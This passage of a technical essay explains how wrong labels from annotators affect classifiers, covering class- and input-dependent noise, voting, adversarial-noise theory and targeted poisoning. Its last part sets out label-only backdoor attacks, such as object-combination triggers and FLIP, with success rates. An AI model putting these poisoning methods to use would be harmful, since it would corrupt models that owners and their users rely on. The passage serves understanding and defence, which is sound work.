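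Another recount found many more wrong classes, which makes the low rate less reassuring for someone buying class labels. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, rechecked 500 COCO images for a benchmark that tests whether AI models report objects that aren't in a picture. Where COCO listed an object as present, the label was wrong in 9.3% of cases and debatable in another 13.8%. Where COCO listed an object as absent, only 1.7% of the labels were wrong and 4.3% were debatable.

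The mistakes included a scooter labelled "motorcycle" and parsley labelled "broccoli". Penquitt and colleagues counted a class as wrong only where an old box and a new one overlapped and had different classes. COCO has no class for parsley, so their annotators may not have drawn a box around it, in which case their count would not include this kind of mistake.

### Errors that depend on the class

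Someone who labels a scooter "motorcycle" has made a mistake with a direction, since nobody would have labelled it "broccoli". The simplest model of such mistakes is class-dependent noise, in which the chance and direction of an error depend only on the true class. A transition matrix T describes it. The entry in row i and column j is

Tᵢⱼ = P(the label is j, given that the true class is i)

and each row adds up to 1. Suppose annotators sort equal numbers of cars, trucks and deer, and often take a truck for a car:

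| True class | Labelled "car" | Labelled "truck" | Labelled "deer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Truck | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Deer | 1% | 1% | 98% |

The noise rate is the average of the three classes' error rates, (3% + 25% + 2%)/3 = 10%. Symmetric noise at the same rate would put 90% in each diagonal cell and 5% in every other cell. Under symmetric noise, 5% of the pictures labelled "car" would be trucks, but here the share is 25/(97 + 25 + 1), or about 20%.

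A classifier with enough data can still learn all three classes, because the correct label is the most common one in every row. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) show in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* that if a class's errors spread evenly over s wrong classes, the correct label remains the most common while the error rate is below s/(s + 1). This limit is 50% for one wrong class and 90% for nine, as in the previous section, and 67% for two.

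Every class has to meet this condition separately, however low the average noise rate is. Suppose a dataset has ten equally common classes, nine of them with perfect labels, but annotators label 60% of the trucks "car". The noise rate for the whole dataset is only 6%. But the most common label for a truck is "car", so a classifier that fits the labels well will call all trucks cars and get 10% of all inputs wrong. More data of the same kind would only make the classifier more confident that trucks are cars.

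Real annotators make mistakes this often. In the CIFAR-100 labels that Wei and colleagues collected, the most common label for pictures of pine trees, shrews and streetcars was wrong. Each class has 500 training images, but the workers used "streetcar" only about 200 times and "man" at least 750 times.

Such errors can lower overall accuracy only by a limited amount. If a share η of the labels is wrong, a classifier's error measured against those labels differs from its true error by at most η. Suppose training finds the classifier that disagrees with the fewest labels. Its true error is at most η above its measured error, which is no higher than the measured error of the most accurate classifier possible. The most accurate classifier's measured error is in turn at most η above its own true error. The trained classifier's true error is therefore at most 2η higher than that of the most accurate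 one.

With 2% wrong labels, accuracy falls by at most four percentage points if there is enough data and training finds the best fit. But the extra errors can all be in one group of inputs. If a group makes up slightly less than 4% of the data, wrong labels on 2% of the data are enough to outnumber the correct ones within it, and the classifier could then get every input in the group wrong. The white dogs labelled "cat" in the earlier example are a smaller group of this kind.

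### Errors that depend on the example

A transition matrix gives every truck the same chance of being labeled a car, although an annotator is more likely to make that mistake with a small pickup than with a fire engine. In input-dependent noise, the chance of an error, η(x), varies with the example x. Wei and colleagues tested their workers' labels statistically and concluded that human errors follow this pattern rather than the simpler class-dependent one.

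Averages by class can therefore hide the same problem as averages over the whole dataset. Suppose a quarter of the trucks are pickups, and annotators label 85% of the pickups "car" but only 5% of the other trucks. The average for trucks is 0.25 × 85% + 0.75 × 5% = 25%, as in the matrix above. A classifier that can tell pickups from other trucks will learn to call pickups cars, even though trucks look safe in the matrix.

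For inputs that are ambiguous to begin with, fewer errors are enough. Take a blurred picture that would correctly be a truck with probability 0.6 and a car with probability 0.4. If annotators label a share ρ of the trucks among such pictures "car" and never make the opposite mistake, the probabilities of the two labels become

- "truck": 0.6 · (1 − ρ)
- "car": 0.4 + 0.6 · ρ

The prediction becomes "car" as soon as ρ exceeds one sixth, or about 17%. The damage is small because even the best possible classifier would be wrong on 40% of these pictures, and the change raises the error rate to 60%. Errors on clear examples have to be much more frequent to change the prediction, but when they do, nearly every prediction on those examples goes from right to wrong.

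Oyen and colleagues trained a small network on artificial data, points on a plane, to compare the effects of label errors in different places. They concentrated some errors near the borders between classes, where examples are ambiguous, and others far from the borders. Errors far from the borders did the most harm, lowering accuracy significantly even at noise rates of 10% and 20%.

The effect was weaker on real photographs. The researchers also mislabelled CIFAR-10 images according to how much each one resembled other classes, and trained on them with four methods designed to handle wrong labels. At 20% noise, accuracy stayed within two percentage points of accuracy with class-dependent errors, and was sometimes higher. At 40%, it was usually lower, by up to eight points. Where the errors fall probably matters little for overall accuracy at the error rates buyers usually accept, at least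 when annotators mix up images that look alike.

Oyen and colleagues expect most real errors to fall on ambiguous examples, which would be the milder case. But some errors in the emotions dataset seem to fall on clear ones. "Hell yeah my brother" isn't ambiguous to an American reader. If raters who don't know the expression consistently label it "annoyance", a classifier can't distinguish those labels from correct ones.

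### Why voting removes some errors and keeps others

In the earlier example, majority voting cut a 10% error rate to 2.8%, but only because the three annotators erred independently. If they had all made the same mistakes, the rate would have stayed at 10%.

In most real cases, annotators' errors are partly shared and partly independent. Suppose all annotators mislabel the same 5% of examples in the same way, and their other errors are independent. For an overall error rate of 10%, each annotator must then mislabel about 5.3% of the remaining examples.

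| Annotators' mistakes | One annotator | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| Half shared | 10% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| All shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With seven annotators, voting removes nearly all the independent errors but none of the shared ones. This lowers the noise rate, but the remaining errors are systematic and do more harm than random ones.

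The relabelled CIFAR-10 images show that real annotators' errors are far from independent. The three sets of labels had error rates of 17.2%, 18.1% and 17.6%, and Wei and colleagues found that majority voting reduced the rate to 9.0%. They picked a label at random when all three workers disagreed, so a voted label could be wrong only if at least two workers were wrong. If errors were independent, at least two workers would be wrong on 8.3% of the images, and the voted label would still be right for some of those. If the wrong labels were also spread evenly over the other nine classes, only about 6% of the voted labels would be wrong.

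All three workers gave the same label to 60.27% of the images, and all three were right on 59.79%. The difference, 0.48%, is about 240 images on which all three chose the same wrong class. Independent and evenly spread errors would have produced about three. Wei and colleagues report that workers often confused cars with trucks and one animal with another, which is one likely source of these shared errors.

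Voting probably didn't correct many of the slang errors in the emotions dataset either. The software tutorial *Google Emotions* notes that the dataset had 82 raters and that at least three checked each comment. If Surge AI is right about the cause, adding more raters from the same background would have left many of those errors, but a single American rater might have caught them.

### Careless and dishonest annotators

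The bad annotator people usually picture, a crowd worker who clicks at random to finish quickly, does less harm to accuracy than any other kind. With ten equally common classes, random clicks are right 10% of the time and spread their errors evenly. If such workers supplied 5% of the labels, they would add 4.5% symmetric noise, which a classifier with enough data tolerates easily.

A worker who always chooses the first option does slightly more harm. Suppose that option is "airplane" and the worker again supplies 5% of the labels. The noise rate is still 4.5%, but every wrong label is now "airplane", so about 31% of the images labelled "airplane" show something else. The classifier can still learn the other classes, because 95% of the images in each one keep their correct label.

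Lazy work of this kind is also fairly easy to spot. Wei and colleagues had a policy of rejecting and blocking workers whose answers followed a fixed or regular pattern. They also paid a large bonus to workers who completed more tasks than average, which rewards speed. Hurried work is harder to catch because a worker can label the easy pictures correctly and guess on the difficult ones. Those guesses are input-dependent errors, and if several hurried workers guess the most obvious-looking answer, they will outvote a careful colleague.

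An annotator who passes the work to a language model would cause a similar problem. The answers would have no suspicious pattern and might be accurate enough to pass the test questions. But if three annotators put the same item into the same model, the owner would pay for three votes that together provide little more information than one.

Carelessness and ignorance are enough to explain the errors in these recounts. None of the recounts identifies an annotator who mislabelled anything on purpose, but comparing old labels with new ones shows only which labels are wrong, not why. A saboteur could therefore hide by copying an ordinary mistake. If honest annotators already label a quarter of the trucks in a dataset "car", a few hundred more trucks labelled that way would look like normal confusion, even if somebody had chosen them carefully.

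## A small number of errors placed where they do most harm

Owners count on test accuracy to expose any harm that wrong labels do. Against a saboteur, this works only if any serious harm lowers accuracy by enough for the test to detect. Theorists have studied errors chosen by an opponent since 1985, and they have found that an opponent who makes a few per cent of the labels wrong can lower overall accuracy by only a few percentage points. But all of that loss can fall on one small group of inputs, as it can with honest mistakes.

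### What the opponent controls

Leslie Valiant introduced the oldest model, malicious noise, in 1985. Each time the learner asks for an example, an opponent supplies it with probability η, choosing any input and any label. The opponent knows the correct rule, how common each kind of input is and what the learner is doing, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, had faulty equipment in mind as much as sabotage. Hardware can corrupt data in unpredictable ways, so they wanted guarantees that hold whatever form the errors take.

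Outside annotators can't supply inputs, but they can look through the whole collection and choose which labels to change, which is called adversarial label noise. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) considers a stronger opponent that can choose which examples to corrupt and replace both their inputs and their labels.

A company faces something like malicious noise when it lets the public submit captioned photographs, and adversarial label noise when it sends its own photographs out for labelling.

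### Two rules that produce the same data

Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once the rate of malicious noise reaches ε/(1 + ε). Such a guarantee must hold with high probability for every possible correct rule and every mix of inputs. For an error of 10%, the noise rate must stay below 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

The proof uses two rules that the learner can't tell apart. Suppose a spam filter receives four kinds of email. Under both rules, lottery scams are spam and personal letters aren't. Under rule A, coupons are spam and newsletters aren't, and under rule B it's the other way round.

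If rule A is correct, the learner receives 1,000 genuine examples of spam (900 scams and 100 coupons) and 1,000 of legitimate mail (900 letters and 100 newsletters). The opponent adds 100 newsletters labelled "spam" and 100 coupons labelled "not spam".

If rule B is correct, the genuine spam consists of 900 scams and 100 newsletters, and the legitimate mail of 900 letters and 100 coupons. This time the opponent adds 100 coupons labelled "spam" and 100 newsletters labelled "not spam". In both cases the learner ends up with the same 2,200 emails:

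| Kind of email | Labelled "spam" | Labelled "not spam" |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery scams | 900 | 0 |
| Coupons | 100 | 100 |
| Newsletters | 100 | 100 |
| Personal letters | 0 | 900 |

The opponent supplied 200 of the 2,200 (9.1%). Kearns and Li measure error separately on spam and on legitimate mail and require both to be low. To get both error rates below 10%, the filter must exactly follow whichever rule is correct, A or B. The data are the same in both cases, so the filter will fail in at least one of them.

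In general, the trick works when the opponent supplies one example for each genuine one it imitates, so η = (1 − η)ε, which gives η = ε/(1 + ε). An opponent with a larger share can still use the trick by behaving honestly some of the time.

More data wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same. Just below the limit, learning is possible but takes a lot of data. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner Δ below the limit needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the candidate rules can label in every possible combination.

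Random errors at the same rate would have mislabelled about one coupon in eleven, and correct labels would have easily outnumbered wrong ones. The opponent does more damage because it places no errors among scams and letters, where correct labels would outnumber them.

Equivalently, the limit means that malicious noise at rate η can force an error of η/(1 − η), which is 2.04% for η = 2% and 5.3% for η = 5%. With enough data, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements with that data does no worse than this. Kearns and Li could therefore also conclude, more hopefully, that learning can compensate for errors of any kind if somebody reliably keeps them few.

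The hopeful conclusion depends on the learner seeing both classes. Suppose a rule requires several conditions to hold at once, chosen from n possible ones. Kearns and Li show that if the learner sees only positive examples, the tolerable noise rate is below ε/(n − 1), where ε is the target error. With 21 possible conditions and a target error of 10%, this bound is 0.5%. The same bound applies to random errors.

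It also depends on unlimited computing time. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* constructs problems that a fast method can learn well under malicious noise at some rate. If the opponent chooses which examples to corrupt, no fast method reaches even 51% accuracy on these problems, even at a noise rate 10 or 100 times lower. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, and the problems are artificial, but the result shows that the choice of examples can matter far more than the number of errors.

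### Changing only the labels

In the worst case, an opponent who controls only labels can cause about twice as much error as one who supplies whole examples, because it chooses where the errors go. The lowest error that a classifier with fixed answers can guarantee under adversarial label noise is about 2η.

The previous section showed why the error needn't exceed 2η, but no learner can guarantee less. Suppose a single input, such as an email that thousands of people received, makes up 2η of the data. The opponent reverses half of the email's labels, which uses up the whole budget of η. The email now has as many "spam" labels as "not spam" labels, and the learner has to pick one. If it picks the wrong one, its error is 2η.

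The factor of two arises because changing a label removes a correct one as well as adding a wrong one. The malicious opponent in the spam example could add wrong labels, but it couldn't seek out and remove the genuine coupons.

### Randomised predictions

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) showed that a learner can reduce the guaranteed error under adversarial label noise from 2η to η by randomising its predictions. A randomised classifier assigns each input a probability for each answer and draws one at random, so it might call an email "spam" 70% of the time and "not spam" the other 30%. Its error is the probability of a wrong answer, averaged over the inputs. For the email with evenly split labels, a fair coin is wrong half the time whichever rule is correct, so the error is η instead of 2η.

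In the general case, Blanc's learner looks for a classifier that disagrees with each candidate rule at most slightly more often than the labels do. The correct rule is one of the candidates, and the labels disagree with it on at most a fraction η of examples, so the classifier's error is at most slightly above η.

To find such a classifier, the learner keeps a weighted collection of rules. It repeatedly finds the candidate rule that its current predictions violate most, relative to the labels, and gives that rule more weight. To classify an input, it draws several rules at random and takes a majority vote. Under the proof, halving the remaining gap above η takes about 16 times as many examples.

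Randomising helps against the other opponents too. With η = 2% and unlimited data, the best guaranteed errors are:

| What the opponent can do | Fixed answers | Randomised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supply whole examples when chance allows | 2.04% | 1.02% |
| Change the labels of chosen examples | 4% | 2% |
| Replace chosen examples entirely | 4% | 3% |

The 3% falls to 2% if the learner also has a trustworthy collection of unlabelled inputs. The first row shows that Kearns and Li's limit applies only to classifiers that give fixed answers, although they say their results also cover classifiers that flip coins. In the spam example, a filter that flipped a fair coin for each coupon and newsletter would be wrong on only 5% of each class.

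No single learner achieves both the 1.02% and the 2%. Suppose one input makes up 6% of the data, and two thirds of its labels are positive. If a malicious opponent may have added the negative labels, the learner must answer "positive" at least 75% of the time to get the best guarantee. If a dishonest annotator may have produced the positive labels by changing correct ones, the learner must answer "positive" at most 67% of the time to get the best guarantee. An owner therefore has to decide which kind of opponent to prepare for.

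The 4% in the table is less alarming than it looks, because it depends on one input recurring very often, such as 2,000 copies of the same picture in a training set of 50,000 images. Blanc sees little reason why a learner shouldn't memorise the labels of such an input. An owner could also have an expert label it once and copy the label to every repeat.

When no input recurs often, a classifier with fixed answers can still get an error rate close to η. It can flip the coin once for each input in advance and always give the resulting answer. Over many different inputs, the flips that raise the error and those that lower it nearly cancel. The extra error is roughly √q times a constant and a factor that depends on the desired confidence, where q is the share of the most common input. If no input makes up more than one in a million, √q is at most 0.1 percentage points.

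### Total error and where it falls

All these guarantees concern error averaged over the whole dataset. An opponent who can't find 2,000 copies of one picture can still find 2,000 similar pictures, such as photographs of a particular brand of car.

In a two-class problem, suppose a group makes up a share p of the data, the classifier can recognise the group, and the labels outside it give no specific information about it. If the opponent reverses a random half of the group's labels, each one is equally likely to be right or wrong, so together they carry no information about the group. This requires changing only p/2 of the labels in the dataset. Reversing slightly more than half of the group's labels reverses the classifier's predictions for the group, as with the trucks labelled "car" in the previous section.

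In practice the opponent would want a majority larger than 51%, since a classifier may not learn the wrong label from one that small. The table also shows what reversing 60% of a group's labels would require, again for a training set of 50,000.

| Group's share of the data | Inputs in the group | Changes that remove all information | Changes that reverse 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2,000 | 1,000 (2% of the dataset) | 1,200 (2.4%) |
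| 1% | 500 | 250 (0.5%) | 300 (0.6%) |

The strict acceptance plan described earlier treats 1% wrong labels as acceptable. A batch whose only errors were the 300 reversed labels in the smaller group would almost certainly pass.

Blanc's learner wouldn't protect the group either. After 51% of the group's labels had changed, it would hedge where a fitted classifier gives the wrong answer with confidence, but it could still be wrong on about half the group. Its guarantee only limits the error over all inputs to η, and being wrong on half of a group that makes up a share p of inputs gives an error of p/2, which is within that limit.

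An opponent who targets only one input is even more dangerous. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied an opponent who knows which test input the owner will ask about and corrupts the training data so that the classifier gets it wrong. Even when a perfect rule exists, the best possible learner's error against this opponent grows in proportion to dη, where d is again the VC dimension.

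Suppose the data contain 20 separate groups, each making up 4% of the data, and labels in one group give no information about the others. An opponent with a budget of 2% can wipe out the information about any one group, but not about two at once. The total error stays small, but an opponent who waits to learn which input matters can attack any input in 80% of the data. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) describes the same concentration for d equal groups, where a budget of η for the whole dataset becomes a budget of about dη within one group.

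Hanneke and colleagues also give a learner that matches their limit, up to a constant factor. It splits the training set into about seven blocks for every example the opponent can change, trains a classifier on each block and combines their predictions by vote. The opponent can then spoil only about one vote in seven. But at a noise rate of 2%, each block contains only about seven examples, which is enough to learn a very simple rule but far too few to train a useful image classifier.

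Ambiguous inputs are easier targets. Chornomaz and colleagues found that when even the best rule makes mistakes, the opponent can raise the error rate by about √(dη), ignoring constants and logarithms. If dη is 1%, √(dη) is 10%.

Some inputs are positive about half the time. For such an input, a good learner must lean towards "negative" if clearly fewer than half of the labels are positive, and towards "positive" if clearly more than half are. Its prediction must switch somewhere between these two cases, and near that point a small change in the labels noticeably changes the prediction. An opponent who knows the target input's correct label can always push the prediction towards the wrong one.

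### What a test set can detect

Suppose a classifier trained on honest labels has an accuracy of 92%, both overall and within the group under attack, and the owner tests it on 10,000 correctly labelled examples. The measured accuracy varies by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 10,000) = 0.0027, or 0.27 percentage points.

If a group's labels carry no information, accuracy on that group falls from 92% to 50%, which lowers overall accuracy by 0.42p, where p is the group's share of the test examples. If the classifier reverses its predictions for the group, accuracy on it falls to 8% and overall accuracy drops by 0.84p.

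| Group's share | Predictions for the group | Loss of overall accuracy | Loss in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | No better than chance | 1.68 points | 6.2 |
| 4% | Reversed | 3.36 points | 12.4 |
| 1% | No better than chance | 0.42 points | 1.5 |
| 1% | Reversed | 0.84 points | 3.1 |

The test set can show the damage to the larger group, so the premise about test accuracy has some value. The smaller group is harder to protect. Suppose the owner raises an alarm whenever accuracy falls so far below 92% that a drop that large would happen by chance only 5% of the time. The alarm would go off in about 46% of cases if predictions for that group were no better than random guessing, and in about 92% if they were reversed.

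These figures overstate how well the test works, because they depend on the owner knowing that the accuracy should be 92%. An owner who has only the supplier's labels has no classifier trained on honest labels for comparison. Even an unbiased estimate from earlier projects would be imprecise, because accuracy varies between training runs. In the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, repeated runs on identical data had a standard deviation of about one point. If the owner's runs vary as much, the total standard deviation rises to about 1.04 points. Then 1.68 points is only 1.6 standard deviations, and 0.84 points is less than one.

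A larger test set reduces only the sampling error. The owner needs about 38,000 test examples for a loss of 0.42 points to equal three standard errors. The loss shrinks in proportion to the size of the group, so for a group one tenth the size, the owner needs 100 times as many examples, or about 3.8 million.

Testing the group separately needs far fewer test examples. About 100 of the original 10,000 come from a group with a share of 1%. The number of those classified correctly would fall from about 92 to 50 or 8, while chance usually moves it by about three. The drop is clear in those 100 examples but hard to see in overall accuracy, which averages them with 9,900 others. The owner therefore needs to guess which groups an opponent might attack, and an opponent can choose a group that nobody has thought to define.

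### When the supplier also labels the test set

In the cases discussed so far, the test labels were correct. If the same supplier provides them, they may contain the same errors as the training labels, and then even testing the group separately can fail to reveal the problem.

Suppose the supplier has reversed the classifier's predictions for a group that makes up 4% of the data, and also reverses all 400 of that group's labels in the test set. The classifier is correct on only 8% of the group, but its predictions match 92% of the reversed labels. The owner measures an overall accuracy of 92% and sees nothing wrong. A classifier trained on honest labels would match only 8% of the group's test labels and score 88.6% overall, so an owner who compared the two would choose the sabotaged one.

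If the supplier reverses a random half of the group's test labels instead, any classifier will score about 50% on the group. The owner might notice something is wrong there, but couldn't tell a good classifier from a bad one.

Honest annotators who misunderstand a guideline will make the same mistake in both the training set and the test set, and the classifier will be scored as correct when it repeats that mistake. Splitting one labelled collection at random into the two sets, as many teams do, makes such shared errors almost certain. To catch them, the owner needs some test labels from people who didn't label the training data and who don't share the first annotators' misunderstandings.

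Even an independent, perfectly labelled test set may contain no examples from a rare group. If a group makes up one in 10,000 inputs, a test set of 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of missing the group entirely.

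## Backdoors planted through labels alone

People who accept a few per cent of wrong labels from outsiders also believe that someone who controls only the labels can't plant a backdoor. This belief matters because a backdoor gives an attacker more control than the errors discussed so far. An attacker who ruins predictions for one group has to wait for an input from that group, but one with a backdoor can often choose when the model fails by adding the trigger to an input.

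In experiments published since 2023, researchers have planted backdoors in image classifiers by changing the labels of between 0.1% and 5% of the training images, leaving the images themselves unaltered.

### Why control of the images seemed sufficient

The best-known early backdoor attack is BadNets, which Tianyu Gu and colleagues published in 2017. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* describes the BadNets attacker as someone who trains the model for the customer and can do anything to the training data. The attacker carries out the classic attack described earlier, adding a small patch to some images and changing their labels.

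The backdoor works because the trigger is easy to learn. Suppose the attacker adds a patch of bright pixels to some pictures of trucks and labels them "deer". The patch is always in the same place and always comes with the label "deer", and nothing else in these pictures explains that label. The network therefore learns to rely on the patch, while still learning to recognise ordinary trucks from the pictures without it.

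Later attackers needed less control over the training data. Some blended the trigger into the image so faintly that people couldn't see it. Others altered only images that already belonged to the target class, leaving every label correct, though such attacks need more altered images and succeed less often. All of these attackers changed the images, however. If an owner collects the images and gets only labels from the annotators, the trigger never appears in the training set, and the network seems to have no way to learn to associate it with the target class.

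One experiment appeared to confirm this. In knowledge distillation, a "student" network learns from the labels that a "teacher" network gives to a set of images. Jha and colleagues planted a conventional backdoor in a teacher, which then gave the attacker's class to 99.9% of images with the trigger. When they trained a student on clean images with that teacher's labels, the student gave that class to only 0.2% of images with the trigger. Other researchers had already proposed distillation as a defence against backdoors for this reason.

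However, the teacher had labelled clean images accurately, and nobody had chosen its labels to pass on the backdoor. When Jha and colleagues chose labels for that purpose, the backdoor worked on 98.7% of triggered images, and the student lost only about 1.4 percentage points of clean accuracy. Distillation labels give a probability for every class, so an attacker has more freedom with them than an annotator has, but annotators' labels are also enough to plant a backdoor.

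Attackers have found two ways to plant a backdoor without altering the training images. They can use a trigger that some of the owner's images already contain, or relabel ordinary images so that the errors together push the network towards the same behaviour as a conventional backdoor.

### A combination of objects as the trigger

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Clean-Image Backdoor*, attacked models that list every category present in a picture instead of choosing one. Each training image for such a model is labeled with a yes-or-no answer for every category. COCO, the collection of everyday photographs mentioned earlier, has 80 categories, so each image has 80 answers.

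These answers are correlated, and the model learns the correlations. AI Singapore's explainer *Clean-image Backdoor* gives the example of a road junction, where a model that recognises a traffic light and a pedestrian becomes more likely to report a car, but not much more likely to report a handbag. An attacker can teach the model a false correlation in the same way, by picking objects that appear together in a small share of the images and changing one answer in each of those images. The model can then learn to overlook an object, report one that isn't there, or mistake one object for another.

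In the main tests, the attacker made the classifier miss objects that were in the image. On two versions of Pascal VOC, a collection with 20 categories, the trigger was a person and a car, and the attacker removed the label "car" from 5% of the images. On COCO, the trigger was a person, a car and a traffic light, and the attacker removed the label "traffic light" from 1.5% of the images. Chen and colleagues tested two kinds of network, ML-Decoder and ML-GCN.

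| Dataset and network | Object missed without the attack | Attack success rate | Average precision, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007, ML-Decoder | 9.4% | 88.1% | 95.2 → 93.7 |
| VOC 2012, ML-Decoder | 10.4% | 85.5% | 95.0 → 93.5 |
| COCO, ML-Decoder | 9.6% | 89.1% | 90.0 → 89.5 |
| VOC 2007, ML-GCN | 23.6% | 93.8% | 90.8 → 89.9 |
| VOC 2012, ML-GCN | 27.8% | 85.0% | 90.1 → 89.2 |
| COCO, ML-GCN | 36.6% | 96.1% | 82.6 → 82.3 |

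The first column of figures shows how often a network trained on the original labels misses the object. The attack success rate counts only the images that this network got right, so ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks. Average precision is a score out of 100 for how well the network separates images that contain an object from those that don't, averaged over all categories.

The abstract of *Clean-image Backdoor* gives an attack success rate of 98%, which was the highest value at any point during training. The rate was between 85.0% and 96.1% for the networks with the best overall score, which are the ones an owner would keep.

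The attacker changes only one answer per image, so the share of wrong answers is even smaller than the share of altered images. On COCO, which has 80 answers per image, changing one answer in 1.5% of the images makes about 0.02% of all answers wrong. On Pascal VOC, the figure is 0.25%. An owner whose contract limits the share of wrong answers would therefore see very few errors.

The attack works better when the trigger combines fewer objects. If the trigger consists of six objects, many images contain some of them but not all, and the correct labels on those images teach the network to keep reporting the object. With two objects, there are fewer such images.

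Average precision drops only slightly overall because most of the damage is in the attacked category. Xu, Yang and colleagues repeated the older attack on VOC 2007 and compared it with their own newer one, which does little damage to that category, in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2026 conference paper). The category's average precision was 74.8 under the older attack and 93.5 under the newer one. A difference of 19 points in one category out of 20 changes the overall average by less than one point, so an owner would have to check each category separately to notice it.

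*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* argues that this isn't a traditional backdoor, because the attacker can't add the trigger to any image it likes. The attacker has less control than with BadNets, but this doesn't make the attack less harmful. Pedestrians, cars and traffic lights often appear together on busy streets, so a model in a vehicle could miss traffic lights every day with no attacker nearby. The attack resembles the example of white dogs labelled "cat", where all the labels in one recognisable group are wrong.

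### A feature that some images already have

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* extends the idea to classifiers that give each image a single class. It builds on shortcut learning, the tendency of networks to rely on any simple feature that predicts the label. If every picture taken on a cloudy day is labeled "frog", the network may learn that clouds mean "frog", whatever else is in the picture.

A useful feature for the attacker has to meet three conditions:

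- The share of images with the feature should match the number of labels the attacker can change. If more images have it, some keep their correct labels and weaken the shortcut.
- The feature should be simple, so that the network learns it before it finds some other explanation for the wrong labels.
- A tiny change to an image should be enough to add the feature, so that the attacker can later turn almost any image into a triggered one.

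Cloudy weather would fail the last condition. The researchers instead used a subtle pattern of brightness in one corner, which some images have by chance. They used this pattern to select 5% of the training images and gave them all the same label. They then measured success separately on test images that had the pattern naturally and on images they had altered to add it.

| Dataset and network | Success on images with the natural feature | Success on altered images |
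|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 61.1% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 89.9% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformer | 62.7% | 39.1% |

All these rates started at about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. On CIFAR-10, the altered images succeeded less often, partly because the researchers limited the size of the change to keep it invisible. Using a feature that was easier to add raised the success rate on altered images but lowered it on natural ones, probably because the new pattern was harder for the network to learn. When the researchers relabelled only 2% of the images, most of the altered images failed, but images with the natural feature still had a high success rate.

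The attacker can't avoid lowering the classifier's accuracy on clean data. If 5% of the training images have the feature, about 5% of ordinary test images have it too. About a tenth of these already belong to the target class. The attack succeeds on 89.9% of the rest, so the classifier wrongly assigns 5% × 0.9 × 0.899, or about 4%, of all test images to the target class. Clean accuracy can therefore fall by up to four percentage points. The paper calls the loss slight, but an owner who knew what accuracy to expect could detect a loss of that size.

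The wrong labels themselves are harder to spot, because the relabelled images came from a fairly random mixture of all the other classes, so no single class had an unusual number of errors.

The researchers didn't test their attack against any defences, and they expect that elaborate data augmentation, which distorts training images to add variety, could disrupt it. They also conclude that their attacks seriously endanger fairness, but their datasets contain digits, animals and vehicles, and they didn't measure error rates for any social group. Their results make it plausible that, in photographs of people, an attacker could choose a feature that is more common in one group, such as a type of background or lighting, so that the harm would fall mostly on that group, but they didn't test this.

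### Labels that imitate a backdoored training run

Jha and colleagues' attack, FLIP ("Flipping Labels to Inject Poison"), does not need any training image to contain the trigger, either by design or by chance. This is possible because a network stores only weights, not the trigger itself, and different training data can lead to similar weights.

A single training step shows why labels have so much influence. For an image x, let z꜀(x) be the network's score for class c and p꜀ the probability it gives that class. Let ∇z꜀(x) be the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise that score fastest. With the usual loss for classification, an image with label y pushes the weights in the direction

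Σ꜀ (1[c = y] − p꜀) · ∇z꜀(x)

where 1[c = y] is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for the others. If somebody changes the label of a truck to "deer", the push changes by exactly

∇z_deer(x) − ∇z_truck(x)

This direction differs for every image. With 50,000 images and nine wrong labels for each, an attacker has 450,000 possible label changes to choose from. In a conventional backdoor attack, images of trucks that carry the trigger and the label "deer" push the network's weights during training. FLIP looks for label changes on clean images that together push the weights in nearly the same way. If the match were perfect at every step, the owner would end up with exactly the backdoored network without ever training on an image that contains the trigger. In practice the match is approximate but close enough to plant the backdoor.

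In the main experiment, the attacker wants the classifier to label trucks with a trigger as deer. Jha and colleagues trained a ResNet-32, a small image network, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They tested two triggers that worked well: a faint wave pattern across the whole picture, called the sinusoidal trigger, and a small black-and-white patch in each corner.

| Labels changed | Noise rate | Success, sinusoidal | Clean accuracy, sinusoidal | Success, corner patches | Clean accuracy, corner patches |
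|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% | 92.4% | 0.0% | 92.5% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 12.4% | 92.3% | 28.4% | 92.4% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 54.9% | 92.1% | 95.3% | 92.0% |
| 500 | 1% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 99.6% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99.4% | 90.7% | 99.5% | 90.8% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 99.8% | 89.9% | 99.9% | 89.9% |

An owner who wants to keep the attack success rate below 50% can tolerate between 0.3% and 0.6% of labels being wrong if an attacker chooses them. If the errors are random, 20% of the labels in the same kind of dataset could be wrong and the classifier would lose only about three points of accuracy. Even the strict acceptance plan described earlier, which treats 1% wrong labels as acceptable, would let through the 300 label changes that give the corner patches a 95.3% success rate.

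The attack's success depends almost entirely on which images are relabelled. When Jha and colleagues picked 1,000 trucks at random and relabelled them "deer", the success rate with the sinusoidal trigger was 16.2%, compared with 99.4% for FLIP. Picking the images that most resembled the trigger raised the rate only to 17.9%. The images FLIP selects therefore don't visibly contain a weak version of the trigger, and a person looking through them wouldn't see what they have in common.

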